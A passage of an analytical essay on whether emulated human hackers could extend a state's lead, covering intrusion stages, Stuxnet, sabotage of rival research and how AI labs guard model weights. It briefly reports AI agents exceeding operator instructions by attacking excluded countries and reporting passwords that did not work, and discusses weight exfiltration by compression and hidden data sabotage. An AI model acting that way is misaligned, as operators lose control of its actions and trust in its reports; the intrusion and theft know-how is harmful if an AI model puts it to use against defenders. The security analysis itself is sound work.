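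Hanson accepts part of Shulman's picture. He expects that in a labour market of emulations, all the workers on a given range of tasks would be copies of one intensely trained person, and would coordinate a little better as a result. A hacking programme might therefore have one original for browsers, another for operating systems and another for firmware, with many copies of each. The state would then have to vet several people for loyalty, which is still far easier than vetting thousands.

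### Many copies or a few fast ones

In all these laws, 10,000 emulations at human speed count the same as 100 at 100 times human speed, because the formulas depend only on total effort. In practice the two groups would differ. Brady and colleagues recommend that different testers work on a program at the same time instead of one after another, because each then finds bugs more often. Copies that start from the same saved state are more likely to find the same bugs, so they need to share what they find and divide up the work.

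Sharing makes a large difference even for machines. In a preliminary experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries reached little more code than 32 simpler fuzzers that didn't learn from their results. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports more than proportional speed-ups from a well-organised group of fuzzers, even after counting communication overhead, and presents this as a possible challenge to the law. But even if a group finds the same flaws more than proportionally faster, it could still need steeply more effort to find new ones.

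Teams of people also gain from organisation. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* describes an assembly-line process for finding bugs, with a plan for coaching people and using them efficiently, and presents evidence that teams are more effective when they cover many targets broadly before studying any in depth. This process would suit an emulated team well because its manager would know what every new copy can do. The owner would probably want many slower copies for the broad first pass and a few fast ones for the targets that remain, since each fast copy would have fewer colleagues to keep informed.

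### What AI agents have shown

Anthropic's researchers made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which give a rough price for copyable hackers of at most about $20 a run and several hundred dollars a finding, not counting the work of checking it. An attacker could not use every finding, so a usable one costs more.

At that price, 100,000 runs would cost less than $2 million, which is trivial for a state. The result doesn't show what those runs would find, because it covers only one number of runs. The argument for emulated hackers depends on what the next thousand runs would find in the same code. Researchers could show this by reporting how many different flaws they found after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs.

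There is reason to expect later runs to find less. People had missed one of the flaws for 27 years, which looks like the pattern that Brady and colleagues described, in which a new tester quickly finds what previous ones missed. If so, the price is low partly because the model is new to the code, and that advantage would gradually shrink as the same model kept searching.

A better model would again count as a new tester. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, a blog post by a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, argues that each gain in capability makes some flaws easy to find and exposes a harder set behind them. It notes that a decade of continuous automated analysis has not exhausted OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and that the prices brokers pay for exploits have risen despite better tools. Prices also rise when there are more buyers, however.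 A chain of exploits for the iPhone's operating system can be priced at $9 million. This isn't comparable with a few hundred dollars for a finding in OpenBSD, because brokers pay for finished exploits against some of the best-defended products. But the gap is so large that an average cost per flaw is a poor guide to the cost of the flaws a state would most want.

The results partly carry over to emulated hackers. They show that copyable workers can divide a large program among themselves, that tests can confirm many of their findings, and that copies need direction. An owner would probably have to assign different files to copies of one person, as the researchers did with their copies.

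The agents' abilities and costs are less likely to carry over to emulations. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that hacking is digital, so developers can generate training data for AI from normal operations, experiments and systems that practise against themselves. Agents can therefore improve with each new model, and in ways unlike any human expert. An emulation would start with a known person's skills and improve as people do, by study and practice. A fast emulation could fit years of practice into a month, but it would still have only one person's talent. Its advantage would be that its owner already knew from that person's career which difficult targets it could handle.

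The first emulations might also be very expensive to run. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. If memory needs grew in the same proportion, one emulated hacker would need several thousand chips, compared with the handful that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated for a mouse. Unless hardware improved greatly first, an owner would leave most routine searching to AI agents and save emulations for work that agents do badly.

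By the time hackers can be emulated, AI agents will probably have been searching the same software for years, and its makers will have patched many of the flaws the agents found. An hour of an emulated hacker's work would then find much less than an hour of a hacker's work does today. How much less depends on whether experts still notice kinds of flaw that the agents miss.

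## From a flaw to an effect: the stages of an intrusion and the time each takes

Writing an exploit is only part of an intrusion. The hacker also has to study the target, get in, stay undetected, move to the systems that matter, and act there. The third step of the argument for emulated hackers assumes that all of this would become so much faster that a new exploit would give access to a rival's working systems before the lead runs out.

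A hacker who thinks faster can read, plan and program faster. The rest of the work depends on when the target acts, such as when an employee opens a message, a company ships an update or an administrator next logs in. Waiting for the target limits the gain from speed, as waiting for machines does in research, but a hacker can buy more machines and can't make a target's staff work faster. If a human expert would spend half of a stage waiting, an attacker 100 times faster would still take about half as long as the expert.

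### Studying the target and getting in

A campaign in 2026 showed that the early stages can take only hours. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks through its own network of internet sensors, reconstructed it almost minute by minute. The target was PaperCut, print-management software that many schools use. Its maker published a notice about flaws in the software on 27 August. On the afternoon of 31 August an operator, probably Russian-speaking, put AI agents to work on them. The agents compared the old and corrected versions of the program, wrote exploits, tested them on a small copy of an office network and listed servers to attack. Just under four hours after starting, they controlled a real server in Australia.

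The next morning the operator launched the full campaign with hundreds of agents, which broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September they had entered at least 440 systems in 48 countries. They were fast because they hardly had to wait for anyone. The flaws were public, the servers were open to the internet, and the operator didn't much care whose they were.

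A state that wants to enter one particular laboratory can't simply attack whichever systems are vulnerable. In May 2026 another AI agent, working from a single human instruction, tried to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the agent listed 84 systems running the tool, found one that was vulnerable, and then looked for other products to attack. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), ordinary good configuration stopped it. An attacker who needs to enter one of the other 83 systems has to find another way in, and thinking faster helps only if another way exists.

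Intruders often get in through a person. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) reconstructs five Russian operations against Ukraine. In one of them, Sandworm, a group that he and others link to Russian military intelligence, emailed employees of Ukrainian power companies in May 2014. Somebody opened the attachment, although the emails came from a Portuguese university's server and contained general information about Ukraine's railways.

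Emulated hackers could write better emails than that, tailored to each recipient, but the recipients would still read them in their own time. Sending more emails would help more than working faster. If each recipient has a 3% chance of opening an attachment on the day it arrives, sending it to 100 people gives a 95% chance that somebody will. But if each also has a 1% chance of reporting it that day, there is a 63% chance that the security staff will hear about it the same day. Recruiting an insider is slower still. A person may take months to decide whether to betray an employer, and an emulation can't meet them in person.

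### Staying inside and moving around

The SolarWinds campaign shows why intruders may want to go slowly. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software monitors computer networks. Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service entered its network in September 2019 and tested whether they could insert code into its product. Customers began to receive the altered product as a routine update in March 2020. The hidden code stayed inactive on each customer's network for about two weeks before contacting its operators. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020, about 15 months after the first entry, while investigating a theft from its own network.

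Faster hackers would have finished the testing and programming sooner. They would still have had to wait for the company's next release and for customers to install it, and they would probably have kept the two weeks of silence, which was meant to avoid suspicion. More hackers could have made a bigger difference than faster ones. According to *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022), the update gave the intruders access to 18,000 organisations, of which they exploited over a hundred. People ran each of these intrusions by hand. A state with 10,000 emulated hackers could have used far more of the openings, if it accepted a greater risk of discovery.

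Spying in particular can take a long time, because the intruders want to read information as the target produces it. Intruders who read faster can get through existing files sooner, but they still have to wait for new ones. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which became public in 2015, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks. According to the online journal Just Security, it copied the security clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors.

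Speed can also give an intruder away. Someone posing as an employee has to keep roughly an employee's pace and hours. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would have 100 days of thought between one morning's login and the next. It could use them for planning, or its owner could pause it and run something else, but the intrusion would go no faster. Lohn adds that too much contact with tools planted inside a network can alert its defenders, which limits how closely a hacker can direct the tools.

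Once inside, intruders usually have to move from the machine they entered to the ones they want. In most companies they want control of the domain, the system that decides which accounts may use which machines. GreyNoise found that the PaperCut attackers got this control in 12 organisations, in between 5 and 144 minutes. They could have done this in more organisations, because they left many of the other victims alone for days. But nearly half of the 440 systems belonged to schools and other educational bodies, which are presumably less well defended than a weapons laboratory.

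The same stage took about five months at the Ukrainian power companies. The computers that run physical equipment are often on a separate network, and some of these networks have no connection to the outside. To reach those, an attacker needs someone to carry a device or file across, perhaps unknowingly, so the wait depends on how often people do this.

### Acting

The last stage of the Ukrainian operation took longer than all the others combined. After reaching the control systems, the hackers needed another fourteen months to learn how to operate them. On 23 December 2015 they remotely disconnected about 30 substations and cut off power to 230,000 people. Ninety minutes later they tried to delete the data on the companies' computers to delay repairs. Employees switched the equipment to manual control and restored power within six hours.

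The whole operation took 19 months, and how much of that a fast hacker would save depends on how the hackers spent the 14 months. If they spent all of it studying, an emulation at 100 times human speed could do the same work in about four days, and the operation would take a little over five months. If they spent half of it waiting for chances to watch the equipment at work, the operation would take about a year. An owner of emulations could avoid much of the study by running a copy of an engineer who already knew the equipment. But more preparation could not have stopped the staff from walking to the switches.

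Theft is often faster than sabotage because the hacker doesn't need to understand how a plant works to copy its documents. Working out which of a million files are worth having may still take time, but fast readers are good at that.

### What AI agents have done from end to end

These cases show what slows down human hackers, but AI agents have now carried out large parts of intrusions themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, cite the case as a sign that other countries besides the United States see the potential of such agents.

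The estimate comes from Anthropic, whose product the hackers used, and it measures shares of work, which may differ from shares of time. If the 10 to 20% of the work that people did also took 10 to 20% of the time, a faster agent could make the whole operation at most five to ten times faster. According to Anthropic, the agent also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Emulated experts could make the decisions and do the checking themselves, at their own speed, if their government let them.

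The PaperCut operator also kept stepping in. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* draws on files the operator left exposed, which record obstacles, user interruptions, code changes and repeated waves of attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from the first look around to control of the whole network. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the full attack. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and 22 steps on average. Newer models may well do better, since these skills have improved quickly. Just Security reports that leading models scored near zero on a set of expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late that autumn.

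Nobody defends AISI's simulated network, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of attracting a defender's attention, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would go unnoticed. At 2% a step, 52% would. An agent that fails in a simulation can also start again on a fresh copy of the network, whereas after a failed attempt on a real network the defenders may know what to look for, which makes the next attempt harder. The same would apply to emulated hackers.

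### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer's theory explains why cyber operations so often disappoint the states that mount them. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly exploits flaws in an adversary's system to turn it against its owner. A state would like to maximise three qualities of such an operation. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity combines how badly the operation harms each target with how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's command of the systems it has entered and of what happens as a result.

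Maschmeyer argues that, other things equal, improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. A hurried attacker studies the target less and makes more mistakes. An attacker who reaches more machines, or more sensitive ones, is more likely to be caught and to do unintended damage. Avoiding both requires longer preparation or a less ambitious operation. Stuxnet, which combined high intensity with careful control, took about five years to develop. He argues that the operations against Ukraine fit the same pattern.

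| Operation | Time to effect | Effect | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers out of action for up to 20 hours | They overlooked backups, which staff used to restore the system before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | Their program sent commands to the wrong addresses, and staff switched to manual control |
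| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted | Little, but the effect was negligible |

Only NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data, did measurable harm to Ukraine as a whole, costing it about 0.5% of a year's economic output. Maschmeyer thinks the attack's scale was partly an accident. The attack led to American sanctions and criminal charges against Russian officers, but it did not change Ukraine's policy towards the European Union.

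Five operations by one state against one neighbour are a small sample, and none of them tests the claim that increasing speed alone reduces both intensity and control. The times are also hard to interpret. The 31 months for the second attack on the power grid include the 19 months that led up to the first. In December 2016 Sandworm was finishing that second attack, starting on NotPetya and already preparing BadRabbit. Some of the delay may therefore have come from the group having too many projects, which more hackers would solve.

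### Would many fast hackers loosen it?

Much of the trade-off between speed and control comes from a shortage of working hours, which emulations would relieve. In the 2016 attack, the hackers hadn't noticed that the power equipment reversed the order of the numbers in each address. A few more weeks of testing on the same type of equipment would probably have revealed the mistake. At 100 times human speed, an expert could do a month's study in about seven hours. A fast attacker could prepare as carefully as a slow one and still be early, at least for work that doesn't require watching the target.

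Emulations would also ease the trade-off between scale and control. Attackers write programs that spread by themselves partly because nobody has enough staff to break into half a million computers by hand. When Sandworm wanted more control over BadRabbit, it required victims to click on a fake update, and the program reached only about 200 targets. Thousands of emulated operators could each handle a few organisations and stop when something looked wrong, so the attacker could work at large scale with much of the care of a small operation.

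So many operators might not all do as they were told. The PaperCut operator told the agents to avoid 28 countries, yet GreyNoise's list of victims includes 20 systems in eight of them. GreyNoise doesn't know why. Just Security warns that an operator can lose control of autonomous hacking agents because their aims differ from the operator's, because an adversary hijacks them, or because groups of them fail in unexpected ways. Copies of a carefully vetted person might follow instructions more reliably, but a large operation would still depend on facts about other people's networks that no operator could know in advance. A few days before the NotPetya attack, the Ukrainian company whose accounting software carried the malware sent its customers a clean update, which seems to have surprised the attackers.

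More hackers don't help with secrecy at scale. Suppose that each organisation the attackers have entered has a chance p of noticing them in any month, and that they are inside n organisations. If the chances are independent, then

average time until somebody notices = 1 ÷ (n × p) months

With p at 0.5%, attackers have ten months on average before the first discovery if they are inside 20 organisations, but only about three days if they are inside 2,000. One discovery can end the whole campaign, because security companies publish what they find and other organisations start looking for it. Copies that use the same tools would also leave the same traces everywhere.

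However, an emulation running at 100 times human speed would experience three days as 300, enough time to read a great deal, take what is useful and leave. Fast hackers could therefore tolerate being discovered in operations that they can finish within days. Speed would help them much less in operations that depend on staying hidden, such as long-term spying or waiting to cause damage at the start of a war.

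Healey thinks secrecy should count as a fourth quality that trades off against the other three. He points to SolarWinds and Stuxnet, whose makers gave up speed to stay hidden, and to a Chinese group that broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021 with little concern for hiding. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that secrecy is a condition every such operation has to meet, since hackers fail if the victim discovers them too early. He notes that the Chinese group began quietly and expanded its attack only after a security company discovered it. He also points out that SolarWinds and the Exchange break-ins were espionage, while his theory concerns operations that disrupt or damage something.

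That last point matters for emulated hackers because speed would probably help them most in stealing, to which the theory doesn't directly apply. Maschmeyer accepts that new technology may change how much of one quality an attacker must give up to gain another, but doubts that it will remove the trade-offs. This seems right for emulations too, although the change could be very large. An attacker who can prepare in a week what used to take two years still faces the trilemma but has far better options.

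Healey also objects that judging operations one at a time misses the cumulative effect of many. This objection would carry more weight with emulations than it does today. Most of the Ukrainian operations achieved little, and each needed months of a skilled group's attention. A state that could run a thousand such operations at once would not need many of them to succeed.

### Keeping access and building a force

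Even successful access does not last. The political scientist Max Smeets argued in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyberweapons are transitory. A hacking tool works only until the target installs a patch, replaces a machine or changes its settings, whereas a stored missile will work against almost any building for years. Using the tool shortens its life further, because victims can study it.

Fast hackers would suffer less from this decay because they could use a tool within hours of finishing it and replace it quickly when it stopped working. But how soon they lost access to a rival's network would still depend on the rival. If each foothold had a 5% chance of disappearing in any month, a state with 100 of them would have about 54 left after a year. A large emulated force could easily replace five a month, provided the rival kept leaving new openings.

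In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Smeets explains why few states have built effective military cyber forces. Such a force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisation that can combine them, and he considers people the most important. Besides hackers, it needs analysts, testers, system administrators, linguists and lawyers. Emulation would make these people much easier to recruit and keep, since an owner could copy a good linguist as easily as a good hacker. It would help less with the organisation and with infrastructure, such as the servers attackers use to hide their origin.

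Organisation would stay difficult, partly because of a common dispute over how to use access to a rival's network. An intelligence service that has broken in usually wants to keep listening, while a military commander may want to shut the network down, which ends the listening. More hackers would produce more of these disputes, and somebody with authority has to settle them. If a minister takes one day to approve an operation, an emulated team running at 100 times human speed waits the equivalent of more than three months. The government could let emulated officials decide instead, but its human leaders would then learn about many attacks only after they had happened.

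The table below gives rough estimates for an attacker working at 100 times human speed against a single target. The best cases resemble the PaperCut campaign, and the worst cases resemble operations that had to wait for people or equipment.

| Stage | Best case | Worst case | What causes the delay in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Hours, when the target uses common products that the attacker already has | Months, hardly faster than a human | The necessary details exist only inside the organisation |
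| First access | Seconds, through a flaw in a server open to the internet | Months, or never | A person has to open a message or agree to help |
| Staying inside | Minutes, because the attacker takes what they need and leaves | Months or years, no faster than a human | The rival has not yet produced the information, or the moment to act has not come |
| Moving to the systems that matter | Minutes, on a poorly defended office network | Months | The systems are on a separate network, and someone has to carry something across |
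| Acting | Minutes, for copying or deleting files | Months | The attacker has to watch a physical process to learn how it behaves, or wait for approval |

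## Breaking into rival research programmes: watching, stealing and sabotaging

A state with emulated hackers would probably use some of them against the rival programmes that threaten its lead. According to the fourth step of the argument, this would lengthen the lead and give the hackers more time to work. They could break into a rival's laboratory to watch its progress, steal its results or sabotage its research. Theft mostly helps a state that is behind, so a leading state would have more use for watching and sabotage.

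### What an emulation programme keeps on its computers

Nearly everything an emulation programme produces is data. A rival most of the way to a human emulation would have recordings from a living brain, microscope images of slices of the same brain, the wiring map traced from those images, the fitted model and the software for each stage. It would also have test results, purchase orders and staff messages about what isn't working.

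Few people understand this work well. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably below 5,000 even if neighbouring fields are included. A national programme would recruit more, but a handful of fast emulated intruders could probably read everything its senior scientists wrote.

### Watching

Intruders who only read could tell the leading state roughly how long its lead would last. Scanning is the easiest stage to time, because it is a matter of counting machines:

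time left = voxels still to scan ÷ (number of microscopes × voxels each one scans per second)

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain contains about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels (three-dimensional pixels) at the resolution needed to trace synapses, and that the fastest electron microscopes image 100 to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for stoppages. A rival with 10,000 of these microscopes, running at the higher rate, would need about 2.4 years to scan a brain. If purchase orders and scanning logs showed that the rival had 10,000 microscopes and was 30% of the way through, the leader would know that scanning had about 20 months left. A real programme would presumably have faster machines, but the calculation would work the same way.

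The timing of the later stages is harder to predict. Checking the traced neurons is slow work, and nobody knows how long it would take to turn a finished map into a working emulation. Intruders would learn how long the rival's scientists expect these stages to take, but those estimates may be wrong.

Watching a rival's programme helps a state decide how to use its lead, though it doesn't make the lead longer. If the state learns that its rival is ten months from success, for example, it knows that an operation like the 19-month attack on Ukraine's power companies isn't worth starting. Like other long-term spying, watching gains little from speed.

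### Stealing a trained worker

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from the know-how behind it. Anyone with suitable computers can use stolen weights at once. Stolen know-how is useful only to someone who also has the data, computers and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every later model too.

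A stolen emulation would combine the two. It could start work the day the thief first ran it, and it would remember what the original person knew, including things nobody had written down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that much of an AI company's know-how exists only in its employees' heads, where a spy has to get at it through bribery or conversation.

The stolen emulation might refuse to help, but the thief would control everything it saw and heard. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates that convincing virtual surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of what the brain itself would need. The thief could recreate the emulation's usual office and never tell it that it had changed hands. If it became suspicious, the thief could restart it from the saved file and try a better story. Hanson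 foresaw a version of this danger in illicit copying.

The file would be very large. Sandberg and Bostrom give order-of-magnitude estimates of the storage a human emulation would need at different levels of biological detail. The table shows how long some of these sizes would take to transfer at one gigabit a second, a good office connection, and at 100 gigabits a second, a large data-centre link. Both columns assume that the thief has the whole link. The first row, for comparison, is an AI model with a trillion two-byte weights.

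| What is copied | Size in terabytes | Time at 1 gigabit/s | Time at 100 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI model | 2 | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| Emulation modelling each neuron's signals and connections | 8,000 | 2 years | 7.4 days |
| Emulation that also models electrical activity within each neuron | 10,000 | 2.5 years | 9.3 days |
| Emulation that also models the cells' chemistry | 1 million | 250 years | 2.5 years |
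| Raw microscope images of the brain | 1 billion | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

Nobody would steal the raw images over a network. A thief could steal a finished emulation that way, but only by filling a very fast link for a week without raising suspicion. An insider would have an easier time, because the emulation's 8,000 terabytes would fit on 400 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, which would fit in a van.

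The file might be smaller. Scaling up from the mouse estimate gives 1,000 to 2,000 terabytes, which would take three to six months to copy at one gigabit a second. Compression would also help, though probably less than it helps thieves of AI models. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small language model to a sixteenth of its size, then repaired the damage with a little extra training, using about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The repaired model lost 1.6% on a standard test of knowledge. This works because the thief can get the same kind of text that the model learned from. No thief has the experiences that made a particular person an expert hacker, so details lost in compression would probably stay lost. After the first theft, though, the thief could keep the stolen emulation up to date by copying only the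 changes.

A thief would also need close to 30,000 of today's chips to run the stolen emulation, because the file is 8,000 terabytes.

The leading state has less to gain from theft than its rivals, because it already has working emulations, while a rival that stole one would skip years of research. The leader might still want a rival's recordings of brain activity and wiring maps, where both come from the same individual. Zanichelli and colleagues note that such pairs are exceptionally rare, and that researchers need them to work out how a synapse's structure relates to its strength. A rival's pairs could make the leader's emulations more accurate. A rival might also have found a way to run an emulation with less computing power, which would let the leader run more hackers on the same hardware.

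### Sabotage, open and hidden

Sabotage is the only one of the three aims that directly slows the rival. Open sabotage destroys things, such as the rival's data. Deleting data is much faster than stealing it, because nothing has to cross the network, so attackers could delete raw images that are too large to steal easily. An emulation programme would be unusually vulnerable, because scanning destroys the brain. Some microscopes shave off and discard each layer after photographing it. If the images were lost, the programme could not scan that person again, and keeping a second copy of a billion terabytes would be expensive. The danger would pass once the programme had reduced the images to a map and a model, which are small enough to back up cheaply.

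The victim of open sabotage knows what has happened and starts repairs. Hidden sabotage leaves researchers working with bad data or faulty software, and they may take months to suspect anything. If the sabotaged work is what the rest of the programme is waiting for, then

delay = corrupted months × share of that work to be redone + time spent finding the cause and rechecking

Suppose intruders corrupt a rival programme's results for six months. If half the work has to be redone, and searching for the corruption and rechecking take another two months, the programme loses five months. If the intruders had deleted the same files on the first day, a rival with backups might have lost a week or two.

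Brain emulation would be a good target for hidden sabotage, because honest errors are common and hard to track down. A nerve fibre one millimetre long passes through about 50,000 images, and Zanichelli and colleagues stress that even rare tracing mistakes can spoil the reconstruction of a neuron. Models with quite different settings can behave similarly, so a model may pass a test even if its settings are wrong. The field also lacks agreed tests of whether an emulation is accurate. Researchers might therefore mistake the effects of a slightly altered map for the brain's normal complexity.

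Another advantage for the leader is that it would already have built what the rival is trying to build. It would own the same kinds of data and software, so it could rehearse the sabotage on its own programme. Its researchers would remember which mistakes had taken them longest to find.

Intruders could sabotage a rival without entering its laboratory. Researchers on brain emulation rely heavily on shared maps and recordings, so a saboteur could corrupt a public dataset and wait for the rival to download it, though the leader's own allies might download it too. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading AI companies, warns in its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) that outside data can carry hidden attacks, much as a bought component can. The draft requires programmes to hold such data apart until software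 and people have checked it, but acknowledges that existing detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

Hidden sabotage requires changes large enough to mislead the researchers but small enough to escape notice. A rival can check for it by comparing results from two teams that worked separately. The length of any delay also depends on whether the sabotaged step was the one holding the programme up.

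### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-documented sabotage of a state programme, shows how hard it is to measure the delay that sabotage causes. The malware attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin gas at high speed to separate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has acknowledged it. The plant's control network had no connection to the internet, and the malware appears to have reached it on portable drives and through contractors.

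David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the attackers began by planting a program that mapped the plant's control systems and sent the map back to them. The United States had centrifuges of a similar design, which Libya had surrendered when it gave up its nuclear programme. According to Sanger, the attackers then tested the malware on these centrifuges until they broke. Israel reportedly also ran tests at Dimona, its nuclear site.

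One version of the malware closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. According to Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analysed the code, it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played them back in a loop, so the operators' displays showed nothing wrong. A later version spun the rotors far above their normal speed for about 15 minutes, and about four weeks later slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. Langner argues that the attackers could have wrecked far more centrifuges at once but preferred to wear them out, so that Iranian engineers would blame the machines or themselves.

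The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated from inspectors' counts that Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of Stuxnet. A security company in Belarus found the malware in June 2010, after it had spread to computers far outside the plant.

The delay this caused is disputed. American officials told Sanger that the attacks set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the effect was much smaller, noting that Iran's output of enriched uranium grew during 2010. She suggested that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant. Both sides could have their facts right and still disagree, because nobody knows how fast Iran would have gone without the attack. The centrifuges were a design that often broke anyway.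 Iran also had more of them installed than it was using, so losing 1,000 may not have slowed enrichment.

Even by the officials' figures, Stuxnet took five years to develop and caused at most two years of delay. Emulated hackers could shorten the programming, though not the tests on real centrifuges. But a state that attacked an emulation programme would find it just as hard to judge the result. If the rival announced no progress for a year, the leader would not know whether its sabotage had worked or the problem was hard.

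### How well laboratories protect AI models now

No country has a human emulation programme to break into. The closest existing case is the protection of advanced AI models, which are also large, expensive files that can be copied and do skilled work. The usual starting point is a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop.

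| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations, which the most capable can run more than 100 times a year |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six more for stealing know-how.

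The gap between the top two levels depends on effort being scarce. Thiergart and colleagues describe a top-priority operation as comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known and a budget of up to $1 billion. If it lasts three years, that is 3,000 person-years of work. Hardware running 10,000 emulations at human speed could do that much work in less than four months, so a state with that hardware could put a top-priority effort into three targets a year instead of one every three years. The state could not build infrastructure and gain access any faster, and Thiergart and colleagues say states have developed these over decades. Even so, a laboratory protected to level 4 would face attackers that level 4 is not meant to stop.

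It is uncertain how far the laboratories meet these levels, because they don't publish this information. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights posted by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes this and says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its weights, but said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already have many of the measures for levels 1 and 2, that an ordinary company can probably reach level 3, and that some measures for levels 4 and 5 may need government help.

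The SL5 Task Force aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a laboratory to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. Some of the necessary parts do not exist yet. For example, Thiergart and colleagues note that the security features of current AI chips don't cover physical attacks, and that chipmakers need years to add new ones. So in 2026 no laboratory can credibly claim to be safe from a leading state that makes attacking it a top priority.

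The confirmed breaches are more modest than this suggests. In early 2023 an intruder copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work. The *New York Times*, which reported the breach in 2024, said the intruder had not reached the systems that held the models. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, uploaded hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computers to a personal account while he was involved with start-ups in China, and a jury convicted him in 2026. The weights of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024, and its chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked them.

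None of these cases involved a state stealing a leading model's weights over a network. Such thefts may be rare, or they may go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. In two of the three cases, the culprit had legitimate access. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were most concerned about human sources, and thought even the weakest attackers could exploit careless mistakes such as exposed passwords. Emulated hackers would be good at finding those passwords but much worse at befriending an engineer.

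### What resists remote theft, and what it costs

Isolation is the simplest protection. Thiergart and colleagues call for a network with no outside connections, and within it a more restricted zone for the computers that handle the weights, where only tested code with an approved signature can run. Isolation can fail, as Stuxnet showed, but it forces the attacker to rely on people to carry code or data across, which removes most of the advantage of speed.

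Limits on outgoing data protect large files even after an intruder has got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits. Brown and colleagues describe the thief's position with a simple model:

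days to steal = compressed size ÷ data that the thief can send out each day

chance of success = (1 − p)^days

where p is the chance that the defender notices on any given day. Suppose that the thief can send out 10 gigabytes a day and that p is 0.5%. A 2-terabyte AI model would take 200 days, and the thief would succeed 37% of the time. If the thief compressed it a hundredfold, it would take two days and succeed 99% of the time. An 8,000-terabyte emulation would take about 2,200 years, or 22 years even with the same compression, and the thief would almost certainly be caught.

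Such limits would suit emulations better than AI models, because a person produces very little data compared with the amount needed to store their brain. Someone typing quickly writes about five characters a second, so a hundred emulations typing nonstop at 100 times human speed would produce about 4 gigabytes a day. A limit of 10 gigabytes would hardly affect them, but it would rule out sending a copy of an emulation to another site. Thiergart and colleagues would require a laboratory to move anything that exceeds its limit on encrypted disks, and they think this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. An emulation programme would have a similar problem whenever it wanted more copies at another site.

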